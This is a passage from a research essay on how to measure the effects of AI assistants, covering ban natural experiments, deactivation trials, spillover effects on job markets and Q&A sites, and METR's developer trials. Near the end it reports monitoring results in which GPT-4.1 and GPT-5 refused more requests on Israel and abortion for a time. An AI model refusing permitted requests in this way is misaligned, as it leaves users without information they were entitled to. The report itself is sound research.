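On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. Individual programmers had no say in the timing of the ban. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub users in Italy with similar users in France and Portugal, drawing on a population of 88,022. It covered the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after. In the table, "coding activity" counts new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, while "helping others" counts reviews of other people's code, problem reports and discussions. All changes in the table are relative to the weeks before the ban.

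| Outcome | During the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Coding activity, all users | −6.4% | −0.7% (not significant) |
| Coding activity, newest quarter of users | −15.2% | −8.5% (not significant at 5%) |
| Helping others, all users | −2.8% (not significant) | +9.6% |
| Programming languages new to the user | −8.4% (not significant at 5%) | +1.3% (not significant) |

The result for coding is more convincing because the ban had both a start and an end. An unrelated event could explain the result only if it caused a fall in Italy at the end of March and its effect faded at about the time the ban ended. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 2% to 10%.

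The drop in activity varied by week. Activity was about 8% lower in the first week and 7% lower in the fourth, but close to normal in the third. The fourth week included a public holiday on a Tuesday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. The researchers adjusted for the number of working days, but this does not account for people who also took the Monday off. Holidays and other national events are the main threat to the comparison, because only one country in the study had a ban.

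The other two outcomes need more caution. Bonabi and colleagues conclude that access to ChatGPT increases the help developers give one another by 9.6%. But Italians had access both before and after the ban, so that figure does not compare access with no access. The comparison during the ban, when access was blocked, shows no clear change. The researchers also treat the use of a new programming language as a sign of learning. But ChatGPT may have written the code, so this measure cannot replace testing developers without the assistant.

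A second study of the same ban reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before the ban and the four after. Less experienced Italians became about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down.

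The difference in the studies' lengths probably doesn't fully explain their disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found similar overall results when they looked only at the first week. The studies also used different comparison countries and outcomes. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much people did each week. Beginners could therefore have worked on more days but completed less. Until somebody applies both measures to the same users and dates, the ban provides little reliable evidence about beginners.

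### Why losing an assistant differs from getting one

Bonabi and colleagues describe the 6.4% fall during the ban as a 6.4% gain from having ChatGPT. That is correct only if losing an assistant reverses the effect of getting one. For the experienced caseworker in the earlier model of skill, adopting the assistant raised the value of her work by 5 points, but an outage six months later would lower it by 33 because her own skill had faded. A manager who used the outage to estimate the assistant's benefit would count her loss of skill as part of that benefit.

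An outage measures short-run dependence. If output drops further at each successive outage, users may be losing skills, but they may also be giving the assistant more of their work. Very short outages can understate dependence, because people may postpone a task for two hours and finish it that evening. Diaries can help identify such delays. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of knowledge workers who went without a language model.

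People also look for ways around a ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian developers who listed an employer were about half as likely to release software in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing blocks also rose in Italy. The researchers thought that developers might have lost time setting up these tools, which would be a disruption caused by the ban rather than a measure of ChatGPT's usefulness. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change. Their 2024 paper replaced this version of the work.

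Researchers can randomise the loss of access instead of waiting for a ban. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially.

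Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The two-week group also saw more people in person, but its working hours did not change significantly. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Loneliness fell more among people who had had their accounts longer, but the drop did not depend on how many hours a day they used AI. That could mean the effect of using ChatGPT builds up over time, although early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

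Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. If the break had only temporarily removed an effect of ChatGPT, the gap should have shrunk once people started using it again. Participants may have kept new habits, such as calling a friend. The two-week group said they were using AI less than the one-day group, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the final survey. Everyone knew how long they had been asked to abstain, so expectations may have influenced their answers. The trial accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

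### Model retirements and age limits

Companies now withdraw individual models that many people rely on. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. After protests, it temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and in early 2026 it announced that developers would lose access that February. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the August replacement as a natural experiment in forced migration. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the backlash. In 402 of them, users expressed a personal attachment to the model. Other users complained that the change had ruined workflows they had carefully developed.

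These posts reveal kinds of harm that a survey might have missed, but people who did not mind the change had little reason to post. The replacement also affected users around the world, so no country could serve as a control. Researchers with usage data could compare people who had relied on GPT-4o with people who had already switched to another model, and see whether their sleep, work or contact with friends changed differently after August. They could also compare paying and free users before and after GPT-4o returned. In both cases they would need to check whether the groups were already following different trends, because people chose their model and whether to pay. They would also need measures of well-being from before August, which the company's logs do not provide.

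An age limit on companion apps would offer a better comparison, because users do not choose their date of birth. If an app barred everyone under 18, researchers could survey 17- and 18-year-olds before and after the rule took effect and compare how each group's loneliness changed. Some 17-year-olds would lie about their age or move to another app, which would make the effect look smaller. Others would turn 18 during the study, so researchers should count each person in the group they started in. The rule might also affect 18-year-olds whose younger friends had more time for them, and the comparison would then miss part of the rule's effect.

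## Measuring effects on institutions and on people who do not use the assistant

Statisticians call it interference when one person's use of an assistant changes another person's outcome. For example, an age limit can also affect the older friends of the people it excludes. Interference undermines comparisons of users with non-users, because the non-users' outcomes differ from what they would have been if nobody had the assistant.

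### A job with 200 applicants

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, half of them strong candidates, and the employer has time for 20 interviews. Without assistants, 50 applicants write a polished letter, and 40 of those 50 are strong. The employer picks 20 of the 50 at random, so each of them has a 40% chance of an interview and everyone else has none. If an assistant helps one of the other applicants write a polished letter, her chance rises from zero to 20/51, or about 39%.

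Now suppose a lottery gives the assistant to a share of the applicants, and everyone who has it sends a polished letter.

| Share with the assistant | Chance of an interview, with it | Chance, without it | Gap between the two | Change for those without it | Change for those with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| 10% | 30.8% | 7.7% | +23.1 | −2.3 | +20.8 |
| 50% | 16.0% | 4.0% | +12.0 | −6.0 | +6.0 |
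| 90% | 10.8% | 2.7% | +8.1 | −7.3 | +0.8 |
| 100% | 10.0% | – | – | – | 0.0 |

When half the applicants have the assistant, a user's chance of an interview is six percentage points higher than it would be if no one had it, and a non-user's is six points lower. Comparing the two groups therefore makes the assistant seem to add 12 points. When everyone has it, the average gain is zero, because there are still only 20 interviews.

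The employer may also stop relying on letters. Strong candidates wrote 80% of the polished letters at first, but they write only 56% once half the applicants have the assistant, so choosing by letter is little better than choosing at random from all applicants, 50% of whom are strong. If the employer draws 20 names at random instead, users and non-users each have a 10% chance of an interview. A study comparing the two groups would find no effect, although the employer now interviews about 10 strong candidates instead of 16. Random selection also has an unintended benefit, because 60 strong candidates who write plain letters had no chance before and now have the same chance as everyone else.

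### Direct, spillover and total effects

The usual definition of an effect, Y(1) − Y(0), assumes that a person's outcome depends only on their own use. With interference, each of the 200 applicants could have a different outcome for every pattern of use in the group, and there are 2²⁰⁰ such patterns. Researchers usually simplify this by assuming that only the share of users matters, and not who they are. *Y*(1, *p*) is then the average outcome of people with the assistant in a group where a share *p* has it, and *Y*(0, *p*) is the average outcome of the others in that group. Three effects follow:

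- The direct effect is *Y*(1, *p*) − *Y*(0, *p*), the gap between users and non-users in the same group.
- The spillover effect, also called the indirect effect, is *Y*(0, *p*) − *Y*(0, 0), the change for people who do not use the assistant.
- The total effect is *Y*(1, *p*) − *Y*(0, 0), the change for users. It equals the direct effect plus the spillover effect.

The last three columns of the table give these effects in order. Researchers also calculate an overall effect, which compares the average for everyone in the group with *Y*(0, 0). This effect is zero in every row because the employer always holds 20 interviews. Without interference, the spillover effect is zero, and the direct and total effects are the same (*Interference and Sensitivity Analysis*, 2015).

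Vaccine researchers have long needed these distinctions because a vaccinated person may also be less likely to infect other people. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* explains the effects with two populations, one partly vaccinated and one not vaccinated at all. The second population is essential because the vaccine can also affect unvaccinated people in the first, so their outcomes don't show what would have happened without it.

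In 2008 Hudgens and Halloran defined direct and spillover effects for a trial that randomises in two stages. As *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes, researchers first randomly assign each group a share of people to treat, then randomly choose who in the group receives the treatment. To study cover letters, they might randomly assign each town a share of 0%, 50% or 90%, then draw lots to decide which job seekers there get access to the assistant. Comparing job seekers with and without access in the same town gives the direct effect. Comparing those without access in the 50% towns with job seekers in the 0% towns gives the spillover effect.

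The design assumes that interference stays within each group, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls "partial interference". Job seekers who apply for work in the next town would violate this assumption. According to *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020), researchers can estimate the effects without assuming that only the share of users matters, but they need some further assumption of this kind to calculate a valid margin of error.

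Detecting a spillover takes many groups. Suppose 5% of the variation in pupils' marks lies between schools. Then *n* pupils from one school provide as much information about the spillover as *n*/(1 + 0.05(*n* − 1)) unrelated pupils, which is about 18 for a school of 200. Detecting a spillover of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 unrelated pupils per arm, so the trial would need 22 schools, or 4,400 pupils, in each arm. Testing more pupils in each school would help little, because even a very large school would be equivalent to only 20 unrelated pupils.

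*Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes that two-stage trials are rare but possible. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports one in Honduras, in which researchers randomised villages to different doses of a health programme and then randomised households within each village.

Simulations are cheaper than studies of real groups. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, 2026) simulated four settings in which people share resources. In one scenario, four colleagues order dinner on a shared budget of $92, and one of them, who has coeliac disease, has asked the others not to spend the budget on a special gluten-free dish for him. Groups did worse when each person had their own assistant than when one assistant served everyone. The groups were simulated, so the result is only a reason to test real teams, whose members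 might settle such a problem by talking to each other.

### Cover letters after AI writing tools

The cover-letter example has a real counterpart on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short remote jobs. On 19 April 2023, the site launched a tool that writes a letter tailored to a job advert in one click. Only workers on certain membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025; updated November 2026) studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. The paper scored each letter by how closely its distinctive words matched those in the advert.

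Cui and colleagues first compared workers who had access to the tool with workers who did not. Access made cover letters 0.16 standard deviations more tailored. It also raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.4%. They call the callback result only suggestive, because it does not hold under plausible departures from parallel trends.

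Workers with and without access competed for the same jobs, so even a reliable estimate would be close to a direct effect. Workers with access sent 85% of all applications. If employers made the same number of callbacks as before, a gap of 0.38 points between the groups would mean a gain of about 0.06 points for workers with access and a loss of about 0.32 points for the rest. In that case, freelancers could not all expect a gain of 0.38 points.

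The change in the market as a whole was larger. After the launch, the link between a letter's tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The callback link weakened by 70% among letters written with the tool and by 36% among letters written without it, so workers who tailored their own letters also benefited less from doing so. Employers who had hired on the site before reacted more strongly than those who had not. Employers also relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose link with callbacks strengthened by 22%, which could make it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

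These market-wide results come from comparing the site before and after the launch, and the study had no similar site without the tool to serve as a control. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, and ChatGPT may have written some of the letters counted as unassisted. The study is therefore better evidence about AI writing in general than about this tool.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data on coding jobs from the same site, but had a language model judge how well each letter fitted its advert. Before AI writing tools spread, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the asking price by $26, when asking prices ranged from $30 to $250. After the tools spread, employers were willing to pay much less for tailored letters, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they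 hired would complete the job.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market from data that predate the tools and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tend to have higher costs in the model, so they lose out when applicants can compete only on price.

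Cui and colleagues measured actual outcomes and found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled. This does not refute the simulation, because Freelancer.com's tool wrote only about 17% of all letters and employers still had other information to go on. Employers could also have filled the same share of jobs with different people. But the 19% and 14% figures come from an extreme case in a model, and nobody has observed a shift of that size. Reputation scores may also be a weaker substitute than they seem, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation account for only about 3% of the differences in ability.

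### Public answers after ChatGPT

Assistants can also affect non-users through what users stop doing. When a programmer gets help on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, anyone can find the answer later. If she asks ChatGPT instead, nobody else can read the answer.

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with its Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics sites. ChatGPT was a weaker substitute for these four sites. Relative to them, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% after ChatGPT's launch. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the version del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs published in 2024 found a 25% fall within six months.

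The site's monthly count of new questions has since fallen 99% from its 2014 peak, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the count peaked long before generative AI, so ChatGPT cannot have caused the whole decline. Techzine reports that many users also blame hostile moderators. Repeating the 2024 comparison with the Russian, Chinese and mathematics sites would not settle how much of the later fall is due to AI, because those sites' users now have capable assistants too.

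The effect varied between communities, even at the start. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) studied Reddit communities where people ask factual questions. Its confidence interval rules out a fall of more than 3.4% around ChatGPT's launch, though larger changes came after the study's main period. Another study had reported a fall of 8.3% in Reddit advice communities.

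Stack Overflow's owners reasonably object that the number of questions is a poor measure. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) analysed over two million questions from 2020 to 2025. The number of easy questions fell sharply, mainly on subjects with plenty of existing data, while difficult questions became more common. If most of the missing questions would have repeated old ones, non-users have lost little, because the old answers are still online.

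Existing posts on question-and-answer sites can't cover software that came out last month, and new questions about it may go unanswered if experts leave as activity falls. A researcher quoted in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* says that routine questions generate these sites' traffic, and the article adds that future AI systems depend on the new material the sites produce. To measure the loss of answers directly, researchers could collect problems with newly released software every few months and test whether someone using only a search engine can find a correct answer.

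### Pay and junior jobs

Two large studies of employment records seem to disagree about whether assistants are changing the labour market. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations that chatbots could easily affect, such as software development, customer support and teaching. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with non-users in the same occupations.

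Chatbot users earned more than non-users, by about 9% if their employers encouraged chatbot use and 4% if not, but those gaps existed before ChatGPT. The estimated effect of chatbot use on pay and hours was close to zero, and the confidence intervals rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut their total hours or their share of early-career staff. Users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, which was the only clear difference.

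The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in other occupations grew by about 10%. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. There is no comparable gap among older workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

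The difference between the countries is not the main reason for the disagreement. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. They calculate that these workplaces could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of the fall in the early-career share of employment, which was about 0.6 points.

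The Danish study compares workplaces within an occupation, while the American one compares occupations. The invented figures below show how much this difference matters. They give the change in junior jobs in three situations, assuming that half the junior jobs in exposed occupations are at firms that adopt AI.

| What happened | Adopting firms | Other firms in the same occupations | Less exposed occupations | Adopting minus other firms | Exposed minus less exposed occupations |
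|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopt AI replace juniors with it | −24% | 0% | 0% | −24 points | −12 points |
| All firms hire fewer juniors because they expect AI to improve | −12% | −12% | 0% | 0 | −12 points |
| School closures in the pandemic left graduates less well prepared | −12% | −12% | 0% | 0 | −12 points |

The Danish results are strong evidence against the first explanation, at least up to the end of 2024. Neither they nor the American gap can distinguish between the other two. Such a comparison removes the effect on non-adopters, which economists call the "missing intercept".

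Humlum and Vestergaard argue that this missing effect is small. In their model, adopters can affect other firms only if the adopters' own pay or employment changes, and neither did. The argument does not cover firms that stop hiring graduates because they expect to need fewer of them, which Humlum and Vestergaard mention as a possible cause. They also report that 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings, but the survey covered only people with jobs in these occupations, so it could not include graduates who failed to get one.

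Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their result as descriptive, not causal. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for education shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 to 9 points, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. That adjustment may remove too much, because AI may do best at the work people learn through formal education. The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 points of their 30-point relative fall since mid-2020 only reversed that boom.

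The payroll sample may also overstate the national gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll records but 2 points in a US government survey, where the confidence interval included zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. Some young people may have moved to smaller firms that the payroll data do not cover.

It is therefore fairly certain that young people's employment has weakened in many exposed occupations, but it is unclear how much of that is due to AI. To test for spillovers, researchers could study firms that have not adopted AI, comparing those in towns where most competitors have adopted it with similar firms in towns where few have. To test for hiring freezes, they could ask managers what they expect AI to do in the next two years, then track how many graduates each firm hires.

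### Counting the load on an institution

AI assistants can create work for an institution even when its own staff never use them. In the Danish survey, 4% of workers who had not used chatbots reported new work because of them, as did 10% of teachers who had not used them. Most of the teachers' new work was monitoring and responding to pupils' use of AI. If a teacher checked homework for AI in time she used to spend planning lessons, official records of hours would not show the change. Workers themselves judged what chatbots had caused, so their reports are more reliable for identifying where new work arises than for measuring how much time it takes.

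Assistants also make it easier to send an institution something it has to read. Cui and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that job applications on LinkedIn rose by 45% in a year, and that many people consider generative AI a key cause. A weaker job market could also have contributed. There was no large increase in applications on Freelancer.com after the site introduced its tool. Cui and colleagues think this may be because the site limits how many applications a worker can send each month.

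Suppose an arts fund receives 1,000 applications a year, gives 100 grants and spends an hour reading each application. If applications rise by 45% and the fund hires no more staff, they can spend only about 41 minutes on each. The fund can still meet its deadlines and award 100 grants, so its annual report might show no change except in the number of applications. To find out whether its decisions have changed, the fund would need to track several outcomes together.

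| Outcome | What the fund could record | Why the figure can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Applications, separately for new and returning applicants | A rise may come from people who could never write an application before, or from the same people applying more often |
| Delay | Median wait, and the wait of the slowest tenth | Staff can keep waits short by reading less carefully |
| Error | Share of decisions that change in a blind re-check | Readers may disagree about borderline cases even when both are careful |
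| Appeals | Appeals per 100 rejections, and the share that succeed | As at the benefits office, appeals may rise only because assistants help people write them |
| Staff time | Hours spent on reading, checking facts, handling appeals and advising applicants | The total can stay the same while one task crowds out another |

Changes in how staff spend their time may be the earliest sign of a problem. If readers spend ten hours a week checking invented references, the fund may have stopped taking calls from first-time applicants long before anyone complains.

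Many of the extra applications may be a benefit. If 300 of the additional 450 come from people who had never applied before, perhaps because they write poorly or in a second language, the fund may be reaching artists it used to miss. A limit of one application per person each year would not exclude them. The fund could impose this limit in a random half of its regions and compare workload and errors with the other half. The comparison would show how much of the burden comes from repeat applications, provided artists could not get round the limit by applying in a neighbouring region.

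## When the comparison group disappears and the product keeps changing

The arts fund can compare regions because it decides which ones have the limit. Researchers who study AI assistants find it increasingly hard to recruit people who will go without one, and the assistant may change before the study ends. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this recruitment problem when it repeated a trial with software developers.

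### METR's two trials with developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between them had little effect on the comparison.

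The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Over 246 tasks, they took 19% longer when they could use it, and at the end they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and more writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks on which AI was allowed were, by chance, slightly harder, and adjusting for the developers' own forecasts reduced the gap to 19%. The result applies to experts working on familiar code with tools that are now well out of date, mainly the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

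In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The table shows how the time per task changed when developers could use AI, as METR (2026) reported in February.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
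| From August 2025, original developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A shift from +19% to −18% is unlikely to be due to chance alone (p is about 0.02 if the two estimates are independent). But six of the original developers did not take part in the second trial, and both later confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, though it calls its new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

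Its main reason is that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. More developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the restriction harder to accept.

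Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long each task took. Some developers also reported that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI.

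### How withheld tasks bias a fair coin toss

Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of the time on 60% of her tasks and 50% on the other 40%. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the average saving is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%. If she withholds half of the second kind from the trial, it includes 20 of them for every 60 of the first kind, and the measured saving is (60 × 10% + 20 × 50%)/80 = 20%. Assignment is still random, and 20% is correct for the tasks in the trial, but it understates the saving across all her tasks.

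This bias can reverse the apparent trend. If better tools raise the saving on the second kind of task to 80%, and she now withholds nine in ten of those tasks from the trial, the true average saving rises to 38% while the trial's estimate falls to 14%.

METR therefore considers its new estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup. That is right only if AI would have helped most on the missing tasks. Developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help, but in the first trial their expectations were wrong even about whether AI saved time overall. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, gives METR's view some support. It found a saving of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference,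 and gave no margin of error. A rough adjustment for the missing tasks and developers, which deliberately leans high, raised the overall saving from 6% to about 20%.

The first trial had the same problem to some degree. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The estimated 19% slowdown may therefore be somewhat too high.

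### Control groups that use AI anyway

People who agree to work without AI may still use it, which researchers call contamination. If a share *u* of the treatment group and a share *c* of the control group use an assistant, the difference between the groups shrinks to about (*u* − *c*) times the effect of using it. For example, if the effect is 10 points, and 90% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group use the assistant, a trial would find a difference of about 6 points.

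Becker and colleagues found only three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings. Cheating is a bigger problem in online studies, as Shen and Tamkin's pilots showed. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes an online writing experiment in which participants had to stay in full-screen mode, which they could leave only a limited number of times, and those writing without AI could not paste text. The researchers removed 35 people from the second of their two studies, but they could not rule out that somebody had copied a story from an AI tool on another device. Removing offenders may also remove the people who rely on AI most.

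Contractor and Reyes had proctors watch for forbidden AI use in the computer lab and then asked students about it in an exit survey. That is practical for a 35-minute session, but nobody can supervise a year of homework. Even cooperative participants may use AI without meaning to. For example, Becker and colleagues let developers in the no-AI condition use search engines, and some search engines run on AI.

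### Estimating the missing baseline

Once everyone in an office has used an assistant for two years, taking it away from some of them measures the effect of losing it, not the effect of never having had it. Bans and outages have the same limitation. The UK government advises evaluators to document exactly how people work before an AI system arrives. The benefits office could record error rates and time per claim, and keep a set of claims that its staff decided unaided. These records become less useful as the rules and staff change, and they provide no baseline for new activities that the assistant makes possible.

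Researchers without a baseline have to estimate what people would have done unaided. METR (2026) tried this with transcripts of seven technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code. It estimated that their assisted tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it, and called this a soft upper bound on the real gain. Epoch AI, a research group, had language models estimate how long engineers would have needed to write the same code without AI. It also treats the result as an upper bound, because unaided engineers would have built less, or built something different.

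Other estimates depend on strong assumptions or on what people believe. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. The median respondent in METR's survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026) thought AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains in value.

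Speed and value differ partly because people take on different tasks once they have AI. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and making four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, and she still spends half the day on each kind of work, so she now makes eight changes. Her old workload would take six hours with AI, a productivity gain of 33%. Her new workload would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises by 41%. Studies that ask how long today's work would have taken without AI therefore tend to overstate the benefit, even if every answer is accurate.

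For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR internal data on how much AI was speeding up research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to internal data did not fully make up for the lack of a comparison group.

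### Comparing one version with another

Researchers can compare two assistants instead of using an unassisted group. The pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody had to turn down the study to keep using AI. But the result doesn't show how either group would have compared with people working without AI.

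A trial that compares only two versions of an assistant cannot measure the effect of either version relative to having no assistant. If *Y*(0) is the outcome without an assistant, the effect of version A is *Y*(A) − *Y*(0) and the effect of version B is *Y*(B) − *Y*(0). The difference between these effects is *Y*(A) − *Y*(B), so *Y*(0) drops out. Suppose users would average 50 points on a loneliness scale without an assistant, 54 with version A and 53 with version B. A trial of the two versions would correctly find that B is better by one point, but it would not detect that B makes users three points lonelier than they would be without an assistant. The developer might then advertise B as good for lonely people.

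A comparison of settings, such as memory switched on or off, has the same limit. Comparing amounts of use can also mislead. If most of the effect comes from the first ten minutes a day, people who use an assistant for one hour will have similar outcomes to people who use it for two. A developer choosing which version to release needs the comparison between versions, but a school deciding whether to allow assistants at all needs the comparison with *Y*(0).

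Researchers could try to compare a later version with no assistant by linking trials that compare version A with no assistant, B with A, C with B, and so on. The errors accumulate, so four independent links with a standard error of 0.1 each give the chain a standard error of 0.2. The chain also assumes that each version's advantage over the previous one would be the same for the people in the original trial, who may have had different habits.

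### An assistant that changes during the study

Suppose a year-long trial begins in January, and the developer replaces the model in July. The old model makes users two points lonelier by July, and the new one reverses that increase by December. The final survey will show no effect. Random assignment still worked, and zero is the correct estimate for that year's sequence of models, but nobody will use that sequence again. Monthly surveys would show that loneliness rose and then fell, and researchers could match the reversal to the update if they knew its date.

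They often don't know it. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, explain why with the acronym "DEEP":

- **Dynamic.** Answers vary by chance, and companies do not disclose every change to a model or to its standing instructions.
- **Ephemeral.** Many answers vanish when the user closes the page.
- **Embedded.** Filters and other software around a model affect its answers, so two products built on the same model can behave differently.
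- **Personalised.** Memory features adapt answers to each user.

As a result, researchers cannot find out how an assistant would have answered a question last year if nobody asked it then. If turnout falls in one state, for example, they cannot check what chatbots had been telling its residents about who could vote.

Metaxa and Engler propose asking many models the same questions every day or week and storing the answers. Their system, AI Watchman, does this weekly for hundreds of social topics. Its preliminary results suggest that GPT-4.1 began refusing more requests related to Israel in August 2025. A month later, as Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, then returned to its usual rate within a week. A single audit would probably have missed that episode. The timing does not show whether OpenAI had deliberately changed anything.

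Monitoring is expensive because each prompt needs 15 to 25 repeats for a reliable result. Asking five models about 300 topics, with one prompt per topic and 20 repeats a week, would produce 1.56 million answers a year. Even then, if a model refuses a prompt half the time, 20 repeats measure its refusal rate only to within about 22 percentage points. Pooling 30 prompts on a subject narrows the margin to about four points. Companies may also take legal action against monitoring, and Metaxa and Engler want legislators to protect it.

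Repeated probing produces a record of an assistant's answers but doesn't measure their effects on people. An automated account with no history may also get different answers than a user does when the assistant draws on two years of their conversations. The record would be most useful alongside a panel survey. If users' beliefs about an election shifted in one month, researchers could at least check whether the answers had shifted first.

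### Keeping some people without the assistant

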